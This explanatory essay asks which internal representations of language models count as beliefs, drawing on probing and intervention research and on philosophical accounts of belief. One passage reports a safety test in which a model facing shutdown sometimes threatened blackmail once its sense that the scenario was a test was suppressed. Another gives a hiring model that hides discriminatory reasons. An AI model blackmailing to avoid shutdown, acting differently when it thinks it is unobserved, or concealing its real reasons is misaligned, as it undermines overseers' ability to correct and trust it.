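# Which internal representations of neural networks count as beliefs

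## What a belief is and what a neural network contains

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a user asks it for the capital of France, it computes long lists of numbers, which the user never sees, before answering "Paris". Researchers can record these numbers and train a small classifier to predict from them alone whether an input sentence is true or false. If the model is given "Paris is the capital of France" and the classifier labels the sentence as true, it is still an open question whether the classifier has found a belief.

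Classifiers of this sort do well on simple sentences. Bürger and colleagues built one that reads a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), it sorted a test set of unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy. So something in the model's activations correlates with truth, at least for sentences of that kind. Whether it counts as a belief depends partly on a philosophical dispute. The intrinsic account holds that a belief is a state inside the believer that exists whether or not anyone interprets it, while the relational account holds that having a belief depends partly on a relation to interpreters. The answer also depends on some older distinctions that both camps can use.

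### Propositional attitudes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something, in the usual philosophical sense, as roughly taking it to be the case. Such a belief need not involve doubt, faith or long reflection. For example, people believe that they have heads and that the coffee mug is on the desk. Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state that we report with a that-clause. "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life" names a subject (Ahmed), an attitude (hoping) and a proposition (what the words after "that" express). Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" do.

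The proposition is the content of the state, and the attitude is the stance that the subject takes towards it. The two vary independently. One person believes that Paris is the capital of France, a second hopes that it is, and a third only imagines that it is. All three states have the same content, but only the first person is mistaken if Paris is not the capital. Philosophers say that belief and desire differ in their direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains this difference in terms of truth and satisfaction: a belief ought to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it.

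On many views, a state is a belief because of its typical causes and effects. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red. Believing that an action will bring about something one wants typically leads to an intention to do it, and believing a proposition typically leads to asserting it when one has reason to be sincere. Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations usually add a similar condition, that a representation of the right proposition counts as a belief only if it is available for inference and planning.

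A network that processes "Lyon is the capital of France" presumably represents that content, if it represents contents at all, just as it does for "Paris is the capital of France". Finding the content therefore shows very little about what the network believes. The Paris classifier has picked up a difference in how the network treats the two sentences, but it is still an open question whether that difference amounts to accepting the Paris sentence and rejecting the Lyon one.

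Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people who study the insides of AI systems need to identify both the propositions a system represents and its attitudes toward them. Active concepts alone don't identify a proposition, because *kill* and *humans* are active both in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from one that has the war as its goal.

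A belief can be occurrent or standing (also called dispositional). Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely crosses his mind. He has the belief occurrently while it does, and only as a standing belief the rest of the time. Similarly, Chalmers says he believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. He prefers the word "judgment" for the active state. An occurrent attitude need not be conscious. On one common reading, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an attitude that is currently influencing behaviour or other mental states, and other people sometimes notice it before the person who has it does.

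### What a transformer computes

Most language models are transformers, which process text in small units called tokens. These are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. First, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a small neural network processes each token's vector separately.

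A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth in the stack, for any one token,

residual stream = initial vector + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of the latest layer.

Every layer reads from this sum and adds its result back into it, so later layers can use what earlier ones computed. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. No single entry has a privileged meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. This is one reason researchers look for meaningful directions in the space, such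 as one that separates true sentences from false ones, more often than for meaningful individual entries.

After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes. The scores are then converted into probabilities. For "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. The system picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs again.

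That probability is for a word, and it can differ from a degree of belief, or credence, that Paris is the capital. After "Many people wrongly think that the capital of Australia is", a good predictor favours "Sydney", because such a text is likely to continue that way.

A neural network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the entries of its matrices, which are set during training and stay the same whatever text comes in. The activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given input, so they change with the text. The values in the residual stream are activations.

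Training first adjusts a language model's weights to raise the probability it gives to the token that came next in a passage, and later to make it produce answers that people rate highly. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses what a system is trained for with how it succeeds. Natural selection favoured reproduction, not accuracy, but humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A network might likewise track truth because doing so helps with prediction. Chalmers adds that the later stage of training often rewards true answers directly, if imperfectly. This argument shows only that training for prediction doesn't rule out truth-tracking. Herrmann and Levinstein call truth-tracking a live hypothesis and say they are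 open to finding nothing belief-like in these models.

### Standing beliefs in the weights, occurrent ones in the activations

Chalmers proposes, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) do in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, that a neural network's standing beliefs would be in its weights and its occurrent beliefs in its activations. A model that nobody is using still has the weights that would lead it to answer "Paris", much as Chalmers still has his belief while asleep. If this proposal is right, the classifier in the opening example can find at most an occurrent judgment, because it reads only activations.

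The match is a good first guide but a rough one, partly because the weights are not a list of stored sentences. The same problem arises with people's standing beliefs. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, and the brain seems unlikely to keep a separate record of each. Similarly, a chess program may regularly bring its queen out early although no line of its code specifies this. The disposition to answer "Paris" could also come from many weights that together produce it while serving other functions, in which case no particular part of the network could be identified as the stored belief.

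Experiments that edit a model's weights suggest that a fact can be stored in a particular part of the model, but in a form that falls short of a belief. Chalmers describes the best-known case, in which Meng and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to certain middle-layer activations in a model called GPT-J. Editing there could make the model place the tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the change affected more than one sentence. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would manage both, so whatever the researchers changed was poorly connected compared with a human belief.

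Standing beliefs also change as evidence comes in, whereas a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed while people talk to it. Suppose a user mentions that she has moved to Lyon and, forty lines later, asks for a restaurant. In the meantime, the information is stored in the activations for the earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it when she asks. It functions as a standing belief, even though the match pairs activations with occurrent beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein encounter a version of this problem when they discuss the philosopher Grace Helton, who argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in the face of strong counter-evidence. They reply that models do learn within a conversation, so Helton's argument could leave them with occurrent beliefs but no standing ones. The weights would then hold unchanging representations that guide action without being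 beliefs. That would be awkward for the stock example, in which the weights are meant to hold the fact about Paris.

Activations also include much that nobody would describe as being in mind. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that its model Claude has a small set of activation patterns, each associated with a single word, that it can report on and use in multi-step reasoning. According to the paper, these patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

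If an occurrent belief is one that is currently steering behaviour, there seem to have been two about the language, and they disagreed. If it has to be available for report and reasoning, there was only one, and it was false. The human notion of occurrent belief leaves some room for both readings, since people also write grammatically without thinking about grammar.

Some philosophers would reject the search for beliefs in activations. On a strict dispositional view, to believe something is to have an overall pattern of dispositions, and a passing thought is a manifestation of that pattern, which is a different kind of thing from a belief. Someone who holds this view can still be interested in the Paris classifier as a detector of signs of belief.

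### Looking inside, and why anyone would

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts some property from them, such as whether a sentence is true. Its input doesn't include the sentence itself, so Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether a person accepts a claim.

In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes an activation or a weight to see how the output changes. If the output changes as one would expect from the supposed content, that is evidence that the network was using that content.

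Anthropic's study includes an intervention similar to the opening example. The researchers asked Claude four questions about France and, each time, made the same edit to its activations, replacing "France" with "China". Claude then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. All four answers evidently depended on one representation. That representation was of a country, not of the proposition that Paris is its capital, so it falls on the concept side of Chalmers's distinction between concepts and propositions.

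All this is laborious, and it would be easier to ask the model what it believes. The trouble is that models contradict themselves, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it is then hard to say which statement gives the true belief. A dog's beliefs about unattended food show in what the dog does. A model that only converses does nothing but talk, so there is no separate conduct to check the talk against. (Models that run code or send email give an observer more to go on.)

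A model that gives a steady answer may still respond inconsistently to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) studied how new evidence changes the estimates of nine open-weight models. When a model had been told a rate, it gave that rate very different weight under two questions that should have had the same answer. Under one question, no evidence moved the rate, and under the other, the rate counted for as much as 54 observations.

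The difference between what a model outputs and what it takes to be true is central for people who worry about AI safety. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, so an evaluator who cannot establish what a model believes cannot tell a lie from an error. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers also define deception, sycophancy and scheming in terms of beliefs and intentions. Herrmann and Levinstein give the more everyday example of a model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations. It could reject someone because of race or gender and give respectable reasons that had nothing to do with the decision.

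Anthropic reports a safety test in which a model acting as an email assistant faces being shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the executive responsible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not resort to blackmail. But the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything, and when the researchers switched off patterns of that kind, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on taking the scenario to be a test.

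That description is natural but goes somewhat beyond the readout. The word "fake" does not specify what is fake, or whether the model has concluded that it is fake or is only considering the possibility. The second half of the experiment gives the description some support, because the behaviour changed roughly as one would expect if the model had lost a belief. Evidence of this kind still won't persuade everyone. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* finds that attributing beliefs to models can help to predict their outputs, but acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all of its results and still deny that the models believe anything.

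## Choosing what "belief" is to mean: a state inside the system or an attitude attributed to it

People can agree about every experiment on a model and still disagree about whether it believes anything, because some hold an intrinsic account of belief and others a relational one.

### Three meanings of "relational"

Philosophers call belief relational for at least three reasons, and only one has to do with interpreters. One reason is grammatical. As Stich (1983) points out in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, "believes" seems to relate a person to something that is believed. John can believe that war builds character, and other people can believe or doubt the same thing. Some philosophers say this thing is an abstract proposition, and others say it is a sentence encoded in the believer's brain. Either way, John could have the belief without anyone ever ascribing it to him.

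Functionalists instead define belief by its typical causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares belief in this sense to a hard drive, which can be made of plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as it does the right things for the computer. Whether something is a hard drive does not depend on anyone observing it.

On the relational account of belief, whether something is a believer depends on its relation to interpreters, in the way that whether a plant is a weed depends on its relation to gardeners. A dandelion has the same roots and flowers whether or not anyone looks at it, but it is a weed only because gardeners don't want it. Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, uses "intrinsic" for the opposite case, in which something exists independently of its relation to outside perceivers or interpreters.

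An intrinsic state in this sense can still depend on its surroundings. Hilary Putnam argued that two people with indistinguishable brains could have different beliefs if they lived in different environments. In his best-known example, the lakes of a distant planet contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. When people there think about what is in the lakes, they are thinking about that liquid, whether or not anyone interprets them. Similarly, an activation pattern could be part of an inner belief state even if it represents Paris only because the training text was about the actual city.

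### Sentences and maps in the head

Most philosophers of mind accept that believing something normally involves having a representation of it in one's head. Jerry Fodor thought that these representations were sentences in a "language of thought", an inner code that all humans share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with a spreadsheet. When someone types 4 into cell A1, the computer forms a sentence in its machine language which means that A1 has the value 4. If column B has to be double column A, the computer then follows rules to form another sentence, which gives B1 the value 8. Fodor thought that people reason in much the same way. Philosophers say, metaphorically, that a sentence is in the "belief box" if it plays the role of a belief, and that the same sentence would be a desire if it were in the "desire box".

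Fodor's main argument was that the ability to think one thought usually comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi, for example, can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. People can also think new thoughts, such as that elephants despise bowling. Both facts are easy to explain if thoughts have parts that a thinker can rearrange.

A sentence in the head is not necessarily a belief. Stich imagines finding a tiny screen covered in English sentences inside his own head. If they were the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, they would have nothing to do with what he believes. Stich thinks that even an exact match with his beliefs would not be enough, with "there is an elephant in front of me" appearing when an elephant came into view and disappearing when it left. If a surgeon could remove the screen without changing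 anything he thought or did, the sentences would only be a by-product of his beliefs. To be beliefs, they would have to play a part in his reasoning, so that covering up "Sven is an Italian" stopped him from concluding that Sven loves pasta. A researcher whose probe reads truth from a network's activations is in much the same position as someone who has found the screen and checked it for accuracy.

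Some philosophers think that the representations are more like maps than sentences. Maps also have parts that can be rearranged, but moving a mountain north on a map changes its distance from the coast and the route to it from the oasis, whereas rewriting one sentence leaves the others as they were. This fits the way that people seem to update many beliefs at once without effort. But the map view makes inconsistent beliefs harder to explain, because a single map can't easily put the mountain in two places. Other philosophers think that the brain's representations resemble those of artificial neural networks and have no sentence-like structure. All of these views are intrinsic accounts.

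Computational functionalism, the broader position to which Fodor's view belongs, also takes beliefs to be internal states that help a cognitive system get from inputs to outputs, whatever the system is made of. Computational functionalists disagree about how to specify the role that makes a state a belief. Commonsense functionalists rely on what everyone knows about belief, for example that people who want a beer and believe there is one in the fridge tend to go to the fridge. Psychofunctionalists use the laws that psychologists discover. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that psychofunctionalists have tended to be more hopeful about a science of belief.

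### What a state is for

A state's causal role may not be enough to explain how it can represent something or how it can be wrong. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan turned to biological function to explain both. Dretske's example is a marine bacterium with tiny magnets inside it. In the northern hemisphere the magnets pull it downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would poison it. If someone holds a strong magnet above the tank, the bacterium swims up and dies. On Dretske's view, the magnets have the function of indicating where the safe water is, so they have misrepresented its direction and not merely stopped correlating with it.

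Dretske did not think that these bacteria have beliefs. He thought a believer needs many such systems, integrated with one another, ready to guide behaviour and acquired partly through learning. He considered exactly how many a matter of terminology. Millikan put more weight on history. In her view, two states could have exactly the same causal role in two individuals but differ in what she calls their proper function, because they evolved or developed in different ways.

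If function depends on history, a model whose weights came from a random number generator would have no beliefs, even if those weights happened to match a trained language model's exactly. It would answer every question as the trained model does, but nothing selected its states, so they would have no functions and represent nothing. Someone who finds this absurd can define content by present causal role alone, as some functionalists do. A defender of Dretske or Millikan can reply that other functions depend on history too, and that a stone that happens to be shaped like a key isn't for opening anything. The case matters little in practice, since every network that anyone uses has a training history. But it does mean that two people could agree about all the effects of a network's activations and still disagree about what the activations represent until they know how the network came about.

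### Evidence from psychology for inner beliefs

The case for inner belief states in humans rests on laboratory results as well as thought experiments. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) use such results to defend a psychofunctionalist version of Fodor's view against those who hold that having a belief is nothing more than having certain dispositions. Porot and Mandelbaum (2021) take the same side.

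People who have to pick out the spades and clubs from a set of playing cards are faster and make fewer mistakes than people who have to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though these are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that the two groups represent the task in different forms, and that negations take extra work. A dispositionalist can say that believing the task to be the negative one involves a disposition to sort slowly, but then has to explain where that disposition comes from.

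In another experiment, participants read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". The researchers then flashed "3" too briefly for participants to notice it consciously, which made them quicker to respond to "8". Flashing "8" did not make them quicker to respond to "3". The effect ran only in the direction of the valid inference, whereas one might expect a mere association between the numbers to work both ways. This suggests that something in the participants' heads had the form of a conditional.

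The best-known evidence concerns how beliefs change. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a dull task, turning knobs, and then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. On the usual explanation, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but $1 was not. Lying for $1 therefore conflicted with people's belief that they were decent, and they resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Related experiments suggest that this process is unconscious. People who choose between two items that they had ranked about equally tend to rank the chosen one higher afterwards, and the effect is larger in people with amnesia, who cannot remember their original ranking.

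The card-sorting and conditional experiments are evidence about the form of mental representations. The $1 experiment is evidence that beliefs change in regular ways, which a dispositionalist could restate as regular changes in people's dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that restating the regularity does not explain it. They argue that beliefs serve as premises in inferences, that inference is a causal process, and that a representation can be a cause in a way that a bare disposition can't. They add that dispositionalists who use representations to explain the regularity have given up their position.

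That last step is less secure than the rest. Muscle fibres explain why a weightlifter can lift 200 kilograms, but her strength is her ability to lift things, and a machine without muscles could be just as strong. The experiments give good reason to think that humans have structured inner states that do much of what people expect beliefs to do. They don't show that believing consists in having such states, and they provide no evidence about whether a language model has any.

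### Belief as a set of dispositions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alien called Rudolfo who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Although nobody knows what is inside his head, it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Dispositionalists explain this by saying that what matters is what he would do in various circumstances. On their view, an inner representation is relevant only because it might give him those dispositions.

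Gilbert Ryle is the best-known source of this approach. In Ruth Barcan Marcus's version, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote in *AI Wellbeing*, people believe something if and only if they are disposed, given their needs, desires and circumstances, to act as if it were so. An objection that goes back at least to Roderick Chisholm is that a belief doesn't by itself lead to any particular behaviour. People who believe that it will rain take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and think that umbrellas help. So a definition of the belief in terms of behaviour has to mention other beliefs and desires, which it was supposed to avoid.

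Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that beliefs cannot be reduced to behaviour, and he counts dispositions to think and feel as part of believing. Someone who believes that there is bourbon in the cabinet will tend to go there when making a Manhattan, and will feel disappointed to find only rye. Including thoughts and feelings also helps account for beliefs that people hide. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought that Stalin's purges were wrong might have said nothing but still felt disapproval and condemned them in his thoughts. Schwitzgebel compares having a belief to having a personality trait. An extravert doesn't need a special "extravert" state in the brain, and people can be more or less extraverted.

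Beliefs can then also be partial. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, someone reads an email saying that a bridge will be closed, drives towards it anyway, and remembers the email only when the bridge comes into view. In another, a woman sincerely says that all races are equal but behaves in ways that suggest the opposite. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described all their dispositions, nothing remains to be found out about what the driver or the woman believes, whereas someone who talks about a belief box has to insist that the sentence is either in it or not.

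Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that memory has more than one compartment. The driver stored the information but failed to retrieve it. The woman has contradictory beliefs in separate stores, and only one of them affects what she says. The philosopher David Lewis recalled that he once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that the railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel, and for a while he didn't put the three beliefs together. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat the puzzle about the planets as empirical too. If people store the belief that there are eight planets but have to work out that there are fewer than 127, they should, other things being equal, take longer to confirm the second statement.

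This reply works, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that their view makes "a hash of our intuitions" about who believes what. The inner belief states they posit may be real without matching the beliefs that people ascribe to one another.

Philosophers often group dispositionalism with relational accounts, although a disposition, such as a glass's fragility, doesn't seem to depend on an observer. They do so because someone has to decide which dispositions go with which belief. Someone who believes their coffee is hot may be disposed both to blow on it and to sneeze at the flowers on the table, but only the first disposition is relevant to the belief. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) describes the relevant dispositions as those "that we are apt to associate" with the belief. If "we" are part of what makes that set a belief, then belief depends partly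 on interpreters. But "we" might only be settling what the word "belief" means, just as people decided how long a metre is without making the height of Mont Blanc depend on them. On that reading, dispositionalism is an intrinsic account, even though it doesn't identify beliefs with inner representations.

### Belief as what an interpreter would find

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett gave interpreters a definite role in their accounts of belief. Davidson asks how an interpreter could come to understand a being whose language is completely unfamiliar. The interpreter would have to work out what the being's words mean and what it believes at the same time, from what it says and does in its surroundings. For Davidson, a believer is something that an interpreter could in principle understand in this way, and a fully informed interpreter would learn all there is to know about what it believes.

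Dennett defines belief in terms of how behaviour can be predicted. We can predict a diver's path through the air from the laws of physics, and a jogger's rising pulse from the function of the heart. Neither method helps much with Heddy, who is boarding up her windows, making phone calls and buying tinned food. But if we suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to be safe, we can see what these actions have in common and guess what she'll do next. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. On his view, a system believes something if its behaviour follows a pattern that the intentional stance captures well and the other methods would miss.

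Heddy would follow this pattern even if nobody were watching. Davidson and Dennett therefore require only a possible interpreter. Curry's dissertation, also called *How Beliefs are like Colors*, requires an actual attributor who identifies the pattern with taking the world to be a certain way. Interpretivists also have to decide what makes an interpretation good. They have traditionally appealed to norms, such as treating the system as rational. But Curry (2020) argues in *Interpretivism and norms* that people follow many different norms when they ascribe beliefs, so interpretivists must either accept that the relevant norms vary with the context or stop treating belief as essentially governed by norms. Davidson and Dennett accept that two incompatible interpretations can sometimes be equally good, with no further fact to decide between them.

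Interpretivism attracts the most suspicion when it is applied to machines. DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that it ascribes minds to them too freely. Someone can predict what a robot vacuum will do by supposing that it wants to clean the flat, or what the chess computer Deep Blue will do by supposing that it knows how to play, but these machines may have nothing like the states that the words describe. He argues that such descriptions come easily because people evolved to read the minds of creatures with similar brains, and fluent text triggers the same ability in the wrong setting. He expects "believe" and "know" to mislead people about what a language model is, because the words carry assumptions about human psychology.

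As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, Dennett counts something as a believer only if ascribing beliefs to it explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. This rules out thermometers, and probably the vacuum, whose program is simple enough to describe. It doesn't rule out a sufficiently good chess computer, as Dennett accepts, and it doesn't seem to rule out language models either. Knowing how a transformer works is little help in predicting its answer about the capital of France, but we can predict the answer fairly well by supposing that it believes the capital is Paris.

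DeVita would say this is exactly the mistake, but calling it a mistake assumes that beliefs are inner states of the kind brains have, which interpretivists deny. His warning about confusion is stronger, because it holds even if interpretivists are right. A reader who learns that a model "believes" something may well imagine more than an interpretivist means.

Chalmers offers a compromise he calls quasi-interpretivism. A system that can be interpreted as believing something has a "quasi-belief", whether or not it also has a real belief. DeVita finds this hollow, because a model might have rich internal states that we would overlook if we spoke only of quasi-beliefs. He proposes to describe models without psychological vocabulary. His counterpart to belief, the B-state, consists in taking a query, comparing it with what the system has learned, and producing answers with levels of certainty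 between 0 and 1. Like the notion of quasi-belief, this definition so far describes little more than how a system handles questions. DeVita leaves it to experimenters to find out what inside a network, if anything, corresponds to a B-state.

### Propositions as a measuring scale

The two camps can share a good deal if they are careful about what the proposition in a belief report is doing. Matthews (2011), in *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes*, traces one suggestion to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Paul Churchland, Hartry Field, Robert Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson began to compare belief reports to measurements. To say that a stone weighs 10 grams is to relate it to a number, but the number isn't inside the stone and doesn't push the scales down. People use numbers because some relations among them match relations among weights. If *m* is the function that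 gives each object its weight in grams, then

*a* is at least as heavy as *b* exactly when *m(a)* ≥ *m(b)*, and

*m(a and b together)* = *m(a)* + *m(b)*.

On the measurement view, we use propositions to represent the logical relations among beliefs, as we use numbers to represent how weights are ordered and add up. Suppose Maggie believes there are no pandas in Tibet, and John believes there are none in northern Tibet. Her belief entails his, and we can see this from the sentences that report the two beliefs. "That there are no pandas in Tibet" locates Maggie's state on a scale, much as "39 degrees" locates a patient's temperature.

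The obvious objection is that beliefs don't follow the relations among propositions as reliably as weights follow the relations among numbers. Two stones together always weigh the sum of their individual weights, but people constantly fail to believe what follows from their beliefs. Stich remarks that mathematics would be much easier if they didn't. A defender can reply that no scale uses every relation among its numbers. Twenty is twice ten, but a room at 20°C isn't twice as hot as one at 10°C. Similarly, some entailments among propositions may correspond to nothing in the believer. The defender must still say which ones do correspond to something, and that depends on how the particular believer reasons.

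A patient's temperature is a state of the body that would exist without thermometers. Similarly, a belief can be an intrinsic state even though people describe it by relating it to a proposition. The measurement view allows this but doesn't require it, and Davidson and Dennett accepted the measurement view without adopting Fodor's account of belief. The view also allows two schemes of interpretation to differ as Fahrenheit and Celsius do, while recording the same facts. An inner belief state in a network therefore need not look like a proposition. A pattern of activations could be the belief that Paris is the capital of France without having one part for Paris and another for being a capital.

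### What to look for in a network

Fodor's view, by contrast, gives a researcher reason to look for those parts. Whatever stands for Paris in "Paris is the capital of France" should turn up again in "Paris is north of Lyon". The truth classifier described earlier cannot show this, because it labels "Paris is the capital of France" and "Snow is white" the same way. At best it has found something like the belief box, and the content of the sentences must be represented elsewhere. A researcher could also copy Stich's test with the screen by blocking the representation and checking whether the inferences that need it fail. If the representation is map-like, changing one fact should also change related facts. The edit that made GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome did this only in part.

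On Dretske's or Millikan's view, the researcher also needs to know why training preserved a representation. A representation that is active for "Paris is the capital of France" might track what is true or what people usually write, since the sentence is both true and commonly written. If training preserved the representation because it helped to predict what people write, then its function may be to indicate what people write, however well it correlates with truth.

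Psychofunctionalism is harder for a network to satisfy than commonsense functionalism, which requires only that a state have the familiar causes and effects of belief. For a psychofunctionalist, belief is whatever obeys the psychological laws of human belief, so a network would need states that behave like those of the people who lied for a dollar in the cognitive dissonance experiment. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that artificial systems may fail this test because they are built so differently from humans. Some philosophers consider this an objection to psychofunctionalism, which they call chauvinistic.

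A dispositionalist or an interpretivist should begin with the model's behaviour in as many situations as possible. Probes and interventions can still help them predict what the model would do in untested situations. An interpretivist also needs to check whether ascribing beliefs to the model predicts its behaviour better than a description of its design and training does.

A system's beliefs are sometimes stored outside its neural network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which combine a language model with stored files. Park and colleagues built a group of these agents that live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent records what it observes in English, and the language model reads the important entries when it plans the agent's day. One agent, whose description included the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what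 they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have beliefs on almost any account, because an interpreter can make sense of what they do and their stored sentences affect their behaviour. As they put it, "their language of thought is English!" On this view, the sentences that count as the agent's beliefs are in a text file, and a researcher who examined only the network's activations would miss them.

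The accounts disagree most clearly about a state that never affects behavior. Suppose that a network represents a fact and draws inferences from it, but later layers always cancel the results, so that no input would ever lead to a different output. A Fodorian could still call this state a belief, but an interpretivist would have no behavior on which to base the attribution. The two could agree more easily if a model had learned to deny a fact when asked but relied on it when writing code. The Fodorian would look for a representation of the fact that feeds into the coding, the interpretivist would conclude from the code that the denials are insincere, and both could say that the model believes the fact.

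## What colour shows about the two meanings

Curry thinks "belief" names at least two things, though philosophers who ask whether a network has beliefs usually suppose it names one. People attribute beliefs to one another in everyday life, and he calls these attitudes of belief. Some cognitive scientists also posit beliefs as working parts of a mind, and he calls these cognitive states of belief. Plainer names for the two kinds are "attributed beliefs" and "inner belief states".

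According to Curry, most philosophers of mind treat the two meanings as the same. When a father says his daughter believes it is raining, they take him to be talking about a state inside her, whether he knows it or not. Curry thinks this is a mistake, and he uses colour to explain why.

### Surfaces and how they look

A surface's reflectance is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. Red things, for example, reflect more of the long wavelengths than blue things do. Physicalists about colour say that a thing's colour is its reflectance, or the physical structure that produces that reflectance.

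One difficulty comes from the eye, which has only three types of colour receptor, called cones. Each type adds up the light it receives across the spectrum and gives more weight to some wavelengths than to others. Roughly,

cone response = sum over all wavelengths of (incoming light × reflectance × sensitivity of the cone).

The visual system receives only these three sums, and surfaces with very different reflectances can produce the same three. Such surfaces, called metamers, match in colour under a given light (Byrne and Hilbert 2003, *Color realism and color science*).

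Conversely, one surface can look different to different people. In February 2015 someone posted a photograph of a striped dress on Tumblr, and people argued online about its colours. By Curry's figures, about 60% of people see the stripes as white and gold, about 30% see them as blue and black, and about 1% can switch between the two. The proportions vary with the sample. In *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests*, 40% of 52 observers reported white and gold, 29% reported blue and black, and 31% reported some mixture, such as "periwinkle gold".

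The dress itself is blue and black. Rabin and colleagues (2016), in *Blue-Black or White-Gold?*, describe the usual explanation that viewers make different assumptions about the lighting. If the visual system takes the light to be bluish, it discounts some of the blue and the dress looks white and gold. If it takes the light to be yellowish, the dress looks blue and black. Hesslinger and Carbon (2016), in *#TheDress*, found some support for this. When they scrambled the photograph to remove some of the information about the lighting, the difference between 24 white-and-gold viewers and 24 blue-and-black viewers shrank significantly.

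A physicalist can therefore dismiss the case as an illusion caused by a badly lit photograph, but Curry's argument doesn't depend on it. Even in ordinary daylight, where nearly everyone sees the dress as blue and black, one person probably sees a slightly redder blue and another a slightly greener one, and nothing about the fabric's reflectance shows which of them is right. The differences are larger between species. Red mason bees can detect ultraviolet light but not red light, and crocuses that look purple to people probably look yellowish to the bees.

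So the look of a surface and its reflectance are doubly dissociated, since each can vary while the other stays the same. In *Color Relationalism*, Cohen considers cases where two normal perceivers see the same thing as having different colours. If neither sees it correctly, perhaps nobody ever sees any colour correctly. If only one does, it is hard to find a reason for preferring that one. Cohen concludes that both see it correctly, because colours are relations to perceivers and circumstances. A thing can be red for one perceiver and not for another, just as Aristotle was Alexander's teacher but not Cleopatra's.

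Curry also borrows the philosopher Gary Hatfield's comparison of colour to nutrition. Wood's chemistry makes it nutritious, but only in relation to an animal that can digest it, such as a termite. On this view, a surface's reflectance likewise makes it coloured only in relation to an animal that can see colour, though physicists can still use "colour" for the reflectance itself if they find that useful. Curry proposes a similar split between two uses of "belief".

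### The same argument for belief

Curry considers several things that an attributed belief might be, starting with brain states. He relies on familiar arguments against this option. Creatures with very different brains can share a belief, and Putnam's example of a distant planet suggests that people with indistinguishable brains can have different beliefs. Many philosophers responded by identifying beliefs with computational states, which different brains can share.

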